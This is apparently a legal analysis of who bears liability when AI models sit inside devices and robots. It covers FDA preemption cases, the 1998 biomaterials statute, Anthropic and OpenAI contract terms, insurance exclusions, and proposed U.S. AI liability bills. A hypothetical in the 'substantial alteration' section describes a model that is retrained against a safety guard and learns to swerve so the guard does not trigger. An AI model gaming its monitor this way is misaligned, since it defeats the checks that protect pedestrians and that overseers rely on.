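The catheter in *Riegel v. Medtronic* had premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route, in which the agency examines the safety and effectiveness of the individual device. A 1976 statute bars states from imposing safety requirements on devices that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court held that premarket approval sets federal requirements, because the manufacturer must build and label the device as approved. It also held that a jury verdict against an approved design would impose a different requirement. The Congressional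 Research Service report *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* lists strict liability, implied warranty, and negligence in design, testing, manufacture and labelling among the claims that approval can bar.

Medtronic had lost an earlier case, *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), in which the U.S. Supreme Court let Lora Lohr's claims go ahead after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. The pacemaker had reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. At the time, the FDA spent an average of about 20 hours on a 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 on a premarket approval. The agency had compared the pacemaker with older ones and applied rules that covered devices in general, so a jury could find the design unsafe without contradicting any federal decision about it.

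Suppose a firm buys a learned model that proposes insulin doses and builds it into a pump with a guard that limits insulin to 3 units an hour. The guard has no rule for a patient who has just exercised, when the same dose lowers blood sugar further. If the pump has premarket approval, *Riegel* would probably bar a claim that the guard needed such a rule, even if the FDA never considered exercise. This protection is much broader than Geistfeld's proposal that compliance should be a complete defence only for risks the regulator considered. If a coding error let the pump deliver 5 units an hour, the patient could still sue, because the pump departed from its approved design. But the claim must rest on an ordinary state-law duty that matches the federal one, since private parties cannot sue simply to enforce the FDA's rules.

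In *Sikkelee*, Lycoming remained open to liability because it could have asked the aviation regulator to approve a safer design. The maker of an approved medical device can also ask the FDA to approve a change, and can strengthen some warnings before the FDA replies. But Tauber (2024), who writes for a defence lawyers' blog, cites a federal appeals court's reasoning that a state may not require a manufacturer to take steps that federal law only permits.

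The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), a weedkiller case decided in June 2026. John Durnell used Roundup for about 20 years and developed cancer, and a Missouri jury awarded him more than $1 million because the label carried no cancer warning. Seven of the nine justices relied on *Riegel* to reject the claim, since federal law required Monsanto to use the approved label. They also rejected the argument that new evidence had made the label inadequate. Reed Smith's *More on Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026) argues that this should end many claims that a device maker failed to update its warnings, but concedes that the majority did not explicitly discuss claims that match a federal duty.

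Lower courts still disagree about claims over approved devices. In February 2026 a federal judge in Michigan dismissed every claim over a Boston Scientific spinal stimulator, as Yeary (2026) reports. In May a Maryland judge rejected Nevro's argument that federal law preempted all of a patient's claims. Reed Smith's *DiToto Is a Total Mess* (2026) calls that decision poorly reasoned, but the firm defends manufacturers. The decision also came a month before *Durnell*.

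A supplier may be able to use the same defence, because the statute limits what states can require "with respect to a device" and does not restrict the protection to the firm that holds the approval. In January 2025 a Los Angeles judge applied premarket-approval preemption in a suit against several manufacturers over an insulin pump and infusion set, according to Bexis (2025). The provider of the dosing model could argue that a verdict against the model would fault part of an approved pump.

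### Few AI devices take the protected route

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries on 5 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization*, although the agency warns that the list is not comprehensive. Only about one in 77 had premarket approval:

| Route | What the manufacturer has to show | AI entries | State-law claims over design or warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
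| Premarket approval | This device is safe and effective | 21 | Mostly barred |
| De Novo | A new kind of device is safe enough under rules written for it | 40 | Courts disagree |
| 510(k) | The device is equivalent to one already on the market | 1,553 | Usually open |

AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a study that found almost the same proportions, with 1,376 of the 1,430 devices authorised up to the end of 2025 taking the 510(k) route. So for most AI devices, FDA clearance does not stop an injured patient from suing.

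The De Novo route is for devices that have no older equivalent but do not need premarket approval. For each new type of device, the FDA typically writes "special controls", which may cover testing, data security and labels. Courts have to decide whether these controls are specific enough to count as federal requirements under *Riegel*.

Katelyn Dickson, who has type 1 diabetes, crashed her car in October 2022 after her blood sugar fell dangerously low. She blamed her Dexcom G6, a sensor worn on the skin that sends glucose readings to a phone or receiver, for failing to alert her. In *Dickson v. Dexcom Inc*, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana held in July 2024 that the special controls for this kind of monitor were specific requirements. Her claims about its design and label would add to those requirements, so federal law preempted the claims.

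The judge gave Dickson one more chance to support her claim about the warnings. She alleged that injury reports had risen from 226 in 2018 to 2,822 in 2023, but the judge wanted evidence of a different or more serious risk than Dexcom had already reported to the FDA. She could not provide it and lost that claim in September. This requirement is hard for patients to meet because the manufacturer usually holds the data that would show a new risk. However, a rise in reports may only mean that more people are wearing the device.

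Other judges have been more cautious about preemption. In 2021 a federal judge in Georgia declined to find it for the same monitor because the FDA had not yet published its controls as a regulation. A New York judge also declined to find it in 2023, in a case about a different device. FMG Law's *A De Novo Look at the FDA's De Novo Classification Process and Preemption* concludes that De Novo classification can lead to preemption but does not do so automatically. In August 2026 a Michigan judge sided with Dexcom, but mainly because the patient had not shown that the court had jurisdiction over the company. Hudson (2026) notes that the opinion contains little analysis of preemption.

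Simon, Shachar and Cohen (2024), in *Innovating Preemption or Preempting Innovation?*, predict that the Supreme Court would probably let patients sue over De Novo devices. They think it should, because lawsuits make manufacturers bear the cost of risky new technology and provide a backup if the regulator misses something. *Durnell* could help either side. The Court read *Riegel* broadly, which favors manufacturers, but it also stressed that Monsanto had to use one exact label, whereas special controls usually set conditions for a whole type of device and let the manufacturer choose how to meet them.

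The answer could affect far more than 40 AI devices. Once the FDA creates a new device type, later manufacturers can sell equivalent devices through the 510(k) route, but they must meet the same special controls. If those controls preempt claims over the original device, later manufacturers will want the same protection. A Utah judge accepted a similar argument for a 510(k) device in 2019, but the Ninth Circuit rejected one in a blood-clot filter case a year later because the controls dealt with infection and other risks common to many devices.

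### Five cents of Teflon and the law of 1998

Suppliers of implant materials faced a different problem. In the 1980s the Texas firm Vitek sold jaw-joint implants that contained DuPont's Teflon. Many of the implants broke down inside patients' jaws, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had sold only about five cents' worth of Teflon for each implant.

DuPont won nearly all of these cases under the ordinary law on component suppliers, but defending them cost it millions of dollars. It stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and other suppliers withdrew too. The sales were too small to justify the risk of lawsuits on that scale. Makers of pacemakers, artificial joints and heart valves feared running out of materials.

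Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which generally frees suppliers of raw materials and components from liability for harm that an implant causes. A supplier can ask the court to dismiss the claims against it before the expensive exchange of evidence begins. The dismissal is with prejudice, so the patient cannot simply sue the supplier again (JD Supra, *Update On Biomaterials Access Assurance Act Litigation*).

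The supplier remains liable in three situations:

- It also acted as the implant's manufacturer.
- It also acted as a seller of the finished implant.
- Its material or part did not meet the contract or the agreed specifications, and this caused the harm.

The patient generally has to sue the manufacturer as well, and the Act does not affect that claim. After the patient wins a judgment, a court can also bring a dismissed supplier back into the case. The patient must show that the supplier's negligence or deliberate wrongdoing caused the harm, and that the other defendants are unlikely to pay in full. If a jury awarded $300,000 against a manufacturer that could pay only $50,000, the patient could then seek the remaining $250,000 from the supplier.

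Patients gave up an easy way to sue a second, often richer, defendant in exchange for a continuing supply of implants. This made sense because suppliers like DuPont had rarely been liable anyway. The exchange looks worse since *Riegel*, decided ten years later. Congress had moved liability towards the manufacturer, but *Riegel* bars the design claim against the manufacturer if the implant has premarket approval. If the supplier's part was sound, the Act can also remove the supplier from the case, leaving some patients unable to hold either company liable.

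### How much of a hip is a component?

Jeffrey Connell's hip implant fractured at the stem, the part that fits inside the thigh bone. DJO Surgical had sold the implant, and the Italian firm Lima Corporate had made the stem. Connell and his wife sued both companies. They settled with DJO, and Lima then asked for dismissal under the 1998 Act.

The stem was much closer to a finished medical product than a lump of Teflon is. But Midpage's *Jeffrey Connell v. Lima Corporate* explains that surgeons could not implant it without a ball for the joint, a socket and a liner. The Ninth Circuit therefore held in 2021 that the stem was a "component part" and that the Act protected Lima. Rogers, Fornadel and Crolley (2021), in *Connell v. Lima Corporate and the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act*, call the stem "near-complete" and describe the court's reading of the Act as expansive.

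The court also held that the Connells could not bring Lima back into the case under the provision for dismissed suppliers. A claim that the stem failed its specifications would have been difficult anyway, because the broken parts had been thrown away after surgeons removed them.

The ruling could matter to a provider whose learned model controls a pacemaker. The model might do most of the difficult work, but it is useless to a patient without a battery, a case and wires, so under the reasoning in *Connell* its importance would not stop it from being a component. The provider would still have to persuade a court that software is a manufactured piece of an implant. That is far from certain, because Congress wrote the Act with plastics and metals in mind. The Act does not protect the provider of a model that reads X-rays, since that model is not part of an implant.

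If courts did apply the Act to models, the provider's liability would depend on the specification. The provider of an AI model used in a pacemaker would usually be safe from suit unless the model missed its promised error rate. The integrator would therefore have to insist on a useful specification, because it would be the main defendant if the model met a poor one and still caused harm.

### Software the device maker did not write

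The FDA also places responsibility on the integrator. Under its guidance *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices*, revised in 2023, a device maker that uses generally available software remains responsible for the device's safety and performance, even though it does not fully control the software's development.

A device maker that uses a supplier's software has to identify the software and its version, explain why it suits the device, test it and assess what could go wrong. For riskier devices, the FDA also expects evidence that the supplier developed the software properly, which may require an audit. It also expects a plan for maintaining the device if the supplier stops supporting the software. If the device maker cannot audit the supplier and the remaining risk is high, the software may be unsuitable.

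In medical-device approval, a guard could make up for missing records about the model, as it can under ASTM's standard. An insulin pump whose separate hardware limits every dose may be safe enough to use a model that nobody outside the provider has examined. Without that limit, the device maker might need access to the provider's training and test records, which the provider could refuse.

Guidance of this kind does not decide injury claims, so a patient could still sue the provider under the rules on components.

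### An insulin system from separate makers

An automated insulin system has a sensor that measures glucose, an algorithm that calculates the dose and a pump that delivers it. The FDA has created a separate device type for each, so that patients can combine products from different companies. No single manufacturer has to integrate the whole system.

The FDA therefore regulates the connections between the devices. Its sensor rule, which the Louisiana court set out in *Dickson*, requires the manufacturer to have a detailed strategy for sending readings securely and reliably to other devices. The manufacturer must also test the sensor's accuracy and disclose how often readings drop out and alerts are false or missed. The FDA wrote these controls partly because a sensor that is good enough for a patient to read may not be good enough to control insulin doses automatically.

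The pump maker has to share its technical specifications with the makers of connected devices, check that those makers have implemented the specifications correctly, and keep the pump safe if the connection fails. When the FDA reviewed the first such pump, Tandem's t:slim X2, it also considered the company's plan for contracts with its partners, including who would investigate complaints and report malfunctions. These arrangements settle in advance much of what the delivery robot's provider and integrator might argue about after an accident.

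Such arrangements may do little for a victim, as a fatal crash in Wyoming shows. According to his father's complaint, Anthony Higginbottom put on a new Dexcom G6 sensor on the evening of 4 August 2020. It showed high readings overnight, and at about 7:28 the next morning, when it read 218, he gave himself extra insulin from his Tandem pump. The pump kept delivering insulin and gave another large dose at 8:43, while he was driving near Cheyenne. His blood sugar fell, and he passed out and hit a county truck. His father alleged that the sensor's readings were wrong and that neither device had warned of the danger.

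The father sued both companies in California. In the August 2024 order, reproduced in FindLaw's *Higginbottom v. Dexcom, Inc*, the judge held that the special controls preempted the claims against Dexcom. Tandem did not get the same protection. It said that its pump had premarket approval, but the complaint alleged that the pump had since moved to the De Novo and then the 510(k) route, and the judge had to accept that allegation at that stage.

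The father could sue over Tandem's pump, but the judge dismissed those claims because his complaint did not identify what was wrong with the pump. His main criticism was that it acted on false readings from Dexcom's sensor. He had a theory of what was wrong with the sensor but could not sue over it, so the judge dismissed those claims too. The judge gave him 21 days to try again.

A better complaint might have treated the pump as the guard and alleged that a reasonably designed pump would limit a second dose so soon after the first, whatever the sensor reported. That claim is about Tandem's own design and does not require a jury to question the FDA's controls on the sensor. But it would have had to be a negligence claim, since California does not allow strict liability for the design of prescription devices.

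### General-purpose models inside devices

The FDA's recent work on AI has focused on how devices change after authorisation. In December 2024 it issued guidance on plans that let a manufacturer get permission in advance for future algorithm updates. By 2025, about one in ten newly cleared AI devices had such a plan, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Approved AI Medical Devices List*. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their working life.

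Neither document sets separate rules on responsibility for general-purpose models that a device maker buys from another firm. The principle for off-the-shelf software still fits these models best, so the device maker is responsible to the FDA. In 2026 the agency cleared a product from Aidoc that uses a foundation model to flag urgent medical scans. Aidoc trained that model itself, so the question of who is responsible for an outside model did not arise.

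When a device maker relies on another firm's hosted model, its advance plan covers only the changes that it has described and knows how to test. If the provider suddenly replaces the model, the device may no longer match what the FDA authorised, even though the device maker changed nothing. A patient whose device had premarket approval might then have the kind of claim that survives *Riegel*. To avoid this, the device maker needs the provider to keep the old version running until the device maker has tested the new one, but the FDA's guidance does not require the provider to do that.

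## Can contracts and insurance move the loss?

The FDA does not make a model provider keep an old version of its model running, so a device maker that needs the old version has to get the provider to commit to this by contract. A contract can also settle whether the provider or the integrator ultimately pays for an injury. It cannot stop the injured person from suing either of them, because she never signed it, and in Europe the product liability directive expressly rules out using a contract this way. A contract also doesn't usually change which firm answers to the regulator.

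### What Anthropic and OpenAI offer business customers

A firm that buys access to a general-purpose model usually starts from the provider's published terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* date from 17 June 2025 and were still current in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. The OpenAI column below describes the company's services agreement of 1 May 2025.

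| | Anthropic (June 2025) | OpenAI (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about how the model performs | None; the service comes "as is" | It will match its documentation in all material respects |
| Cap on each firm's liability to the other | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Payments in the 12 months before the event |
| Exceptions to that cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, unpaid bills |
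| Provider indemnifies the customer against | Intellectual-property claims | Intellectual-property claims |
| Customer indemnifies the provider against | Claims related to the customer's inputs or data, or to prohibited uses | Claims related to the customer's applications or content, or to use that breaks the agreement |

OpenAI has since issued a version dated 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas reports that the new version keeps the 12-month cap and the intellectual-property indemnity. The exceptions to the cap also appear unchanged in ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026).

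Neither provider's indemnity would pay for a broken hip. Both cover claims such as one that the model copied somebody's code, and an integrator may weaken even that protection by adding a guard. Anthropic's indemnity does not apply to the extent that a claim arises from the customer's changes or from combining the model with technology from elsewhere. This exclusion is fairly mild, since a speed limiter is unlikely to cause a copyright claim.

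OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, are harsher. The indemnity for a model's output does not apply if the customer disabled, ignored or did not use a relevant safety feature, modified the output, or combined it with other firms' products. A guard that replaces a command does at least one of these things. An integrator that turned off OpenAI's filter because its own guard was stricter could also lose the indemnity, even though the change made its product safer.

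The customer's promises to the provider matter more for injuries. A robot running on an OpenAI model would very probably have been a "Customer Application" under the 2025 agreement, so the integrator would have had to cover OpenAI's damages and legal fees if the woman sued. Anthropic's version is narrower, but Anthropic could argue that it covers a claim about a turn the model made in response to the robot's camera images, because those images are inputs and the claim is "related to" them.

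The terms also shift responsibility for high-risk uses to the customer. OpenAI's services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and the customer is responsible for obeying the law in any medical use. A firm that used one of its models to propose insulin doses would be in a weak position in a dispute with OpenAI. Anthropic makes customers responsible for judging whether outputs suit their purpose and whether a human should review them.

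These are standard terms, and a large customer may negotiate better ones. A firm that trains navigation models for robots might also offer quite different terms. Still, an integrator that clicks "I agree" should assume that the model provider has not promised to help it with an injury claim, and that the integrator may have promised to help the provider.

### A bank customer who did sign

Contract terms work much better against someone who has agreed to them. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (October 2026) reported that JPMorgan Chase had warned that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will be responsible for any money it loses. The bank's terms support the report, though the agent is one the customer brings, not one the bank supplies.

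JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), last updated on 18 March, lets the bank treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own. The customer is responsible if the agent misunderstands an instruction, does something unintended or exceeds its authority. The bank has since started blocking outside agents that it catches using customers' credentials, Hong (2026) reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*.

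OpenAI's service terms likewise make users responsible for transactions that its agents make for them. If such an agent sent $5,000 to the wrong person, the bank's contract and the model provider's contract could both leave the customer with the loss. The European directive does not cover money lost in this way. The woman on the pavement is in a better position because she has not agreed to any such terms.

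### A $5 million judgment

Suppose her injuries had been far worse, and a court had awarded her $5 million against both firms, finding the integrator 60% responsible and the provider 40%. The integrator has $1 million of liability insurance. The firms' contract caps each one's liability to the other at $200,000, the amount the integrator paid the provider in fees over the previous year.

Under joint and several liability, she could collect the $5 million from either firm. Without a contract, recourse would then leave the integrator with $3 million of the loss and the provider with $2 million. The cap protects both firms, so whichever one pays her can recover only $200,000 from the other, instead of the $2 million owed to the integrator or the $3 million owed to the provider. Nearly all the loss therefore stays with the firm she chose to collect from.

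A court would first have to decide whether the cap covers recourse. Anthropic's wording covers strict product liability and any damages "related to" the terms, which is probably broad enough to include recourse. OpenAI's 2025 wording limited liability "under the agreement", so the integrator could argue that its right to recourse comes from the general law, not the agreement.

The provider can avoid this gamble by getting an indemnity from the integrator. Both companies exempt indemnities from their caps, so the integrator would owe the provider every dollar the provider had paid. The table gives the final result in millions of dollars:

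| Situation | Integrator's own money | Integrator's insurer | Provider | Woman goes unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap and no indemnity | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Cap only, she collects from the integrator | 3.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Cap only, she collects from the provider | 0 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Integrator indemnifies the provider | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrator fails, joint and several liability | 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
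| Integrator fails, each firm owes only its share | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Integrator fails, court clears the provider | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 4.0 |

The first four rows assume that the integrator can pay up to $4 million itself, but a robot start-up may not have that much. If it has nothing beyond its insurance, she collects $1 million from the insurer and the other $4 million from the provider. The provider can claim under its indemnity in bankruptcy court, but it will be one creditor among many. The contract was supposed to move the whole loss to the integrator, but in this case it moves only the part that the insurer paid.

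In states that have limited joint and several liability, the provider owes only its $2 million share, which leaves her $2 million short. She recovers the least if the court decides the model was a sound component and clears the provider.

A provider that wants to be able to collect on its indemnity should ask for proof of insurance with a limit much higher than $1 million. The integrator should ask for a separate, higher cap on injury claims. It should also check whether its insurance covers liability it takes on by contract, because a policy that covers its own negligence may not cover someone else's. Some proposed AI laws would void certain indemnities.

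Liability can also outlast the company that agreed to cover it. Under the new European rules, a manufacturer's liability normally lasts 10 years, or 25 for injuries that take time to appear, so an indemnity from a two-year-old company offers little protection against a claim in 2036. Reed Smith, which notes these time limits, advises component and software suppliers to review their contracts, indemnities and insurance.

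### Writing down who checks what

Caps and indemnities decide who pays after an accident, but contracts can also assign safety work beforehand. In the car industry, the functional-safety standard ISO 26262 requires a carmaker and a supplier that jointly develop a safety-related part to draw up a development interface agreement. The agreement names a safety manager at each firm, the firm responsible for each safety activity, and the documents they will exchange.

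An agreement like that for the delivery robot might include these entries:

| Safety requirement | Who verifies it | What the other firm receives |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes at most one unsafe turn in 10,000 km | Provider | Test results and the conditions of the test |
| The guard brakes before the stopping distance runs out | Integrator | The longest response time it allows the model |
| The guard still works after a model update | Integrator | Its approval, before the provider retires the old version |
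| The robot does not turn sharply beside a person | ? | ? |

The last row is the most useful because it gives two engineers filling in the table a fair chance of noticing conflicting assumptions. The provider may have assumed that the guard would deal with sharp turns, while the integrator assumed that the model rarely made them. Anthropic's terms, by contrast, leave the customer to judge whether the outputs are suitable without giving it the provider's test results.

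The agreement would also be evidence later. In *D'Angelo*, a jury saw the contract that divided up the guards, and a court dividing the $5 million could use this agreement to decide which firm had failed to do its part. The provider might hesitate to sign for that reason, since the more of the robot's safety work it takes on, the more it looks like a firm that substantially participated in the design. I think the risk is usually worth taking, because reporting test results on its own model is very different from designing the robot.

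### Insurers are backing away from AI

All the sums above assume that the integrator's insurer pays. Firms generally rely on a commercial general liability policy for injuries to strangers, and in 2026 insurers have been adding AI exclusions to these policies. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, described insurers in July as gearing up to exclude the risk. By September the standard exclusion for generative AI was on thousands of policies, according to Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. (This ISO writes standard insurance forms and has nothing to do with the car standard.)

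*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counts 2,369 records of AI exclusions in force and reports that no "admitted" product, meaning one from a state-licensed insurer, is available to replace the lost cover. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) warns that the exclusions are also spreading to professional liability policies and that most customers have not checked theirs.

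Most insurers' policies, however, do not mention AI, which could lead to disputed claims, according to a think-tank report described in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026).

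The standard exclusion concerns generative AI, which usually means models that produce text, images or code, so it is unclear whether it would cover a robot with a guard. A model that only outputs speeds and directions may fall outside the exclusion, but one that a provider adapted from a general-purpose model might not. The cause of the injury could also be disputed, and Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects fights over coverage. If a programmer left the braking delay out of the guard, the integrator would say that ordinary software had failed, while the insurer would say that the injury arose out of AI because the model steered the robot at the woman.

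The integrator's two claims can conflict, because it has to blame the model to recover money from the provider and may have to blame its own guard to recover money from its insurer. Lawyers for the provider and the insurer will each read what the integrator told the other.

If the insurer wins, it does not pay the $1 million shown in the table. With the integrator bankrupt, the provider then pays all $5 million under joint and several liability. If the court has cleared the provider, the claimant gets nothing. In Virginia, a policy with an AI exclusion might also not provide the $100,000 of cover that the state requires an operator to have for its robots.

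Some insurers sell dedicated AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and examines a model before setting a price. Such cover mainly protects a firm whose model performs worse than promised, so an integrator would need to make sure it also included injuries to other people.

Insurers so far show little sign of charging customers less for using a certified guard, although in principle they should. Suppose a fleet of forty robots without a guard would cause one $300,000 injury every two years. The insurer would expect to pay $150,000 a year. A guard that prevents 90% of those injuries would cut that to $15,000, so the insurer could offer a large discount.

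An insurer cannot work out from the certificate whether the guard's two rules prevent 90% of injuries. The fleet's claims record will not settle this quickly either, because if accidents happen independently, even a useless guard would have about a 22% chance of going three years without a claim. The guard's logs should be more informative, because the guard will block thousands of commands before anyone gets hurt, and an insurer could ask an engineer to review a sample of the blocked commands.

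## What would recent AI liability laws and bills change?

Some recent laws and bills would stop courts from enforcing the indemnities that model providers ask for. Others would protect certified AI from lawsuits, or stop states from holding AI developers liable. An integrator with a certified guard needs to know whether a certificate or standard protects against liability under each law or bill, whether adding a guard frees the model provider from liability, and whether the two firms can reverse the result by contract. Few of these laws and bills mention guards, so the answers depend mostly on how each one defines its terms.

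### A model bill that keeps the provider liable

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* as a template for state legislatures. The act would declare a "frontier AI model" to be a product, even if the developer delivers it as an online service, and would make the developer its manufacturer. A claimant would no longer have to establish that the AI is a product, as Megan Garcia had to argue in Florida, before reaching the question of defect. The template has no force until a state adopts it.

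If the model is defective, the developer, distributors and deployers that helped cause the harm are jointly and severally liable. "Deployer" includes a firm that integrates or operates the model, so the woman with the broken hip could sue the provider, the integrator and the delivery company together. But each is liable only "to the extent" that its conduct was a proximate cause. A defendant could argue that this phrase limits its liability to its own share of the harm, which would defeat the purpose of joint liability.

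Under the bill, a certificate alone would not protect any of them, because compliance with a regulation, voluntary standard or industry practice "does not by itself defeat liability". The certificate could still be evidence, as it is in most states today.

The bill also voids any contract term that makes another firm in the chain indemnify the developer, but an indemnity from the provider to the integrator would remain valid. In the earlier example of a $5 million judgment, the integrator had agreed to cover everything the provider paid. Without that indemnity, the provider would bear its 40% share, or $2 million, unless the $200,000 cap on the firms' liability to each other still applied. A separate section voids terms that "waive, limit, or predetermine the forum or governing law for claims". A court could read this as a ban on all limits, or only as a ban on choosing the court and the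 law in advance.

The Future of Life Institute argues that only developers have access to a model's design choices, training data and test results, yet they use contracts to pass liability to customers who have little ability to test the model or make it safe. Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms give this argument some support.

The ban also covers indemnities that seem fair. Suppose the provider warned the integrator in writing never to use the model near pedestrians without a limit on sharp turns, and the integrator promised to add one and to pay for any accident if it didn't, in return for a lower price. The bill would void the promise to pay. The provider could still seek contribution, but it would have to prove the integrator's share of the blame in court.

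The bill might not cover the delivery robot at all. A frontier model must be able to perform tasks in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and must be capable of causing serious harm if it ran without meaningful human control. The definition excludes a model built for one clearly defined job that runs only in a "constrained operational environment". A model trained only to steer pavement robots might qualify for that exclusion, although a busy pavement is not very constrained. A general-purpose model the provider adapted for steering probably would not qualify.

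The list of factors for judging a defect also fits automatic guards poorly. It includes safety constraints that engineers set in advance, monitoring, and a way to halt the model, but the main question is whether a natural person could have understood and overridden the model in time to prevent the harm. Nobody watching a screen could have stopped the robot's turn, but a better guard could have stopped it in a fraction of a second.

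### Could a guard count as a "substantial alteration"?

The developer escapes liability as the manufacturer if it proves that somebody else substantially altered the model and that the alteration was the proximate cause of the harm. The alteration must materially change the model's capabilities, behaviour or risk profile in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen. Routine fine-tuning does not count, nor does deployment within the limits contemplated in the developer's documentation.

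An external guard doesn't change the model's parameters, so the same camera images produce the same proposed turn with or without it. The provider might reply that "behaviour" means what happens in the street, which a guard changes when it replaces some of the model's commands. But the provider would struggle to argue that this change was unforeseeable, because engineers have put guards around untrusted components for decades and its own data sheet may tell customers to add one.

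Causation is a bigger obstacle. If a sharp turn got through because no rule covered it, the woman would have been hurt even without the guard, so the alteration of adding it cannot be the proximate cause of the accident.

If the guard brakes hard for no good reason and a load falls on a worker, the guard causes the harm. But if the model's command was harmless, the model may not have been defective, in which case the provider doesn't need the exception. The worker would sue the integrator under ordinary product liability law, which the bill leaves in place.

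The exception might matter if the guard changed the model itself. Suppose the integrator retrained the model on the guard's logs, with a penalty each time the guard braked. Because the guard monitors only what is straight ahead, the model learned to avoid triggering it by swerving. The provider could say that it never foresaw this. The injured person would argue that the retraining was routine fine-tuning and that the provider should have known its customers could do it. She would have a good case if the provider had sold the integrator the retraining tools.

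An integrator that retrained the model might also become a frontier developer, because the term covers anyone who "develops, maintains, or controls" such a model. The bill would then treat the integrator as a manufacturer, and the original developer would remain one too.

So a guard could almost never free the provider from liability by counting as an alteration. It is more likely to do so through the definition of a frontier model, because a provider could cite the certified safety envelope as proof that its single-purpose model worked in a "constrained operational environment". If that argument succeeded, the woman would lose her claim under this bill but keep any claims she has under existing law.

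### The AI LEAD Act: the guard as a product

The best-known U.S. federal bill, the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), would also treat AI as a product. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025. Two more senators joined as sponsors in March 2026, and PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, lists no roll-call votes on it.

The proposed AI LEAD Act would let injured people sue AI developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. It covers any software that makes or facilitates decisions using machine learning, "symbolic models" or other algorithms, whether or not they change. A fixed guard with two rules is very probably covered, so the integrator would be the developer of the guard and the deployer of the provider's model. The Future of Life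 Institute's template, by contrast, excludes software that only follows predetermined rules.

A deployer becomes liable as a developer if it makes a "substantial modification" to the product. The definition excludes a change that "solely reduces or mitigates a new or additional risk", so adding an ordinary guard would not make the integrator liable for the model. A guard that prevents collisions but sometimes throws a load onto somebody might not qualify for this exclusion, because it does not "solely" reduce risk.

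A court would also have to dismiss a deployer at its request if the developer was a party to the case and could pay, and the deployer had neither substantially modified nor deliberately misused the model. This could move liability from the integrator to the provider, the opposite of what people usually expect from a certified guard. The woman would answer that she was suing the integrator as the developer of its own guard. The bill is unclear about what happens when one firm is both deployer and developer, but it would be strange if buying a model gave the integrator immunity for a rule missing from its own guard.

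If the provider were bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the integrator could be liable for everything the provider would have owed, and could then seek repayment from the provider. When both firms are at fault, each is "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Despite the words "jointly and severally", this seems to make each firm pay only its own share. If the integrator caused two thirds of a $300,000 loss, the woman might have to collect $200,000 from it and $100,000 from the provider.

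On certificates, the bill follows section 4 of the Restatement, so complying with a safety statute or regulation is evidence but not conclusive proof. The bill does not address private standards.

Its rule on contracts differs from the template's. A developer may not include a term that "unreasonably limits liability" in its contract with a deployer. This rule could void a cap equal to one year's fees, but whether it would void an indemnity is less clear, because an indemnity moves liability to another firm without limiting it. Lawyers for a model provider might therefore rely on indemnities under this bill and on caps under the template.

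The head of the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, supports the bill and says in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* that victims of AI should have the same access to a jury as victims of any other product. Opponents say the bill could stifle innovation, that uncertainty about liability could deter start-ups, and that existing law already gives some protection, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The National Law Review questions whether it is fair for the bill to apply to lawsuits over harm that happened before it became law.

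States could keep or pass stronger protections, so a state that had adopted the Future of Life Institute's template could probably still enforce most of it.

### The RISE Act: immunity in return for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) in the U.S. Senate. It would make an AI developer immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. Reckless developers would not be immune. To qualify, a developer would have to publish how it trained and tested the model, the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, and the model's known failures. It would also have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or finding a serious new kind of failure.

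No learned professional steers a delivery robot, so the bill would not affect the woman's claim. It could affect a claim over the insulin pump if a doctor relied on a model's advice and set the patient's dose too high. If the model's provider had published everything the bill requires, the patient could not sue it. A firm that sells the model under its own brand also counts as a developer, so the integrator could be immune too, leaving the patient with a claim against the doctor. But if the pump acted on the model's advice automatically, with only a fixed guard checking the dose, the immunity would probably not apply, because no professional would have exercised judgment. The bill does not treat a certified guard as a substitute for a licensed professional's judgment.

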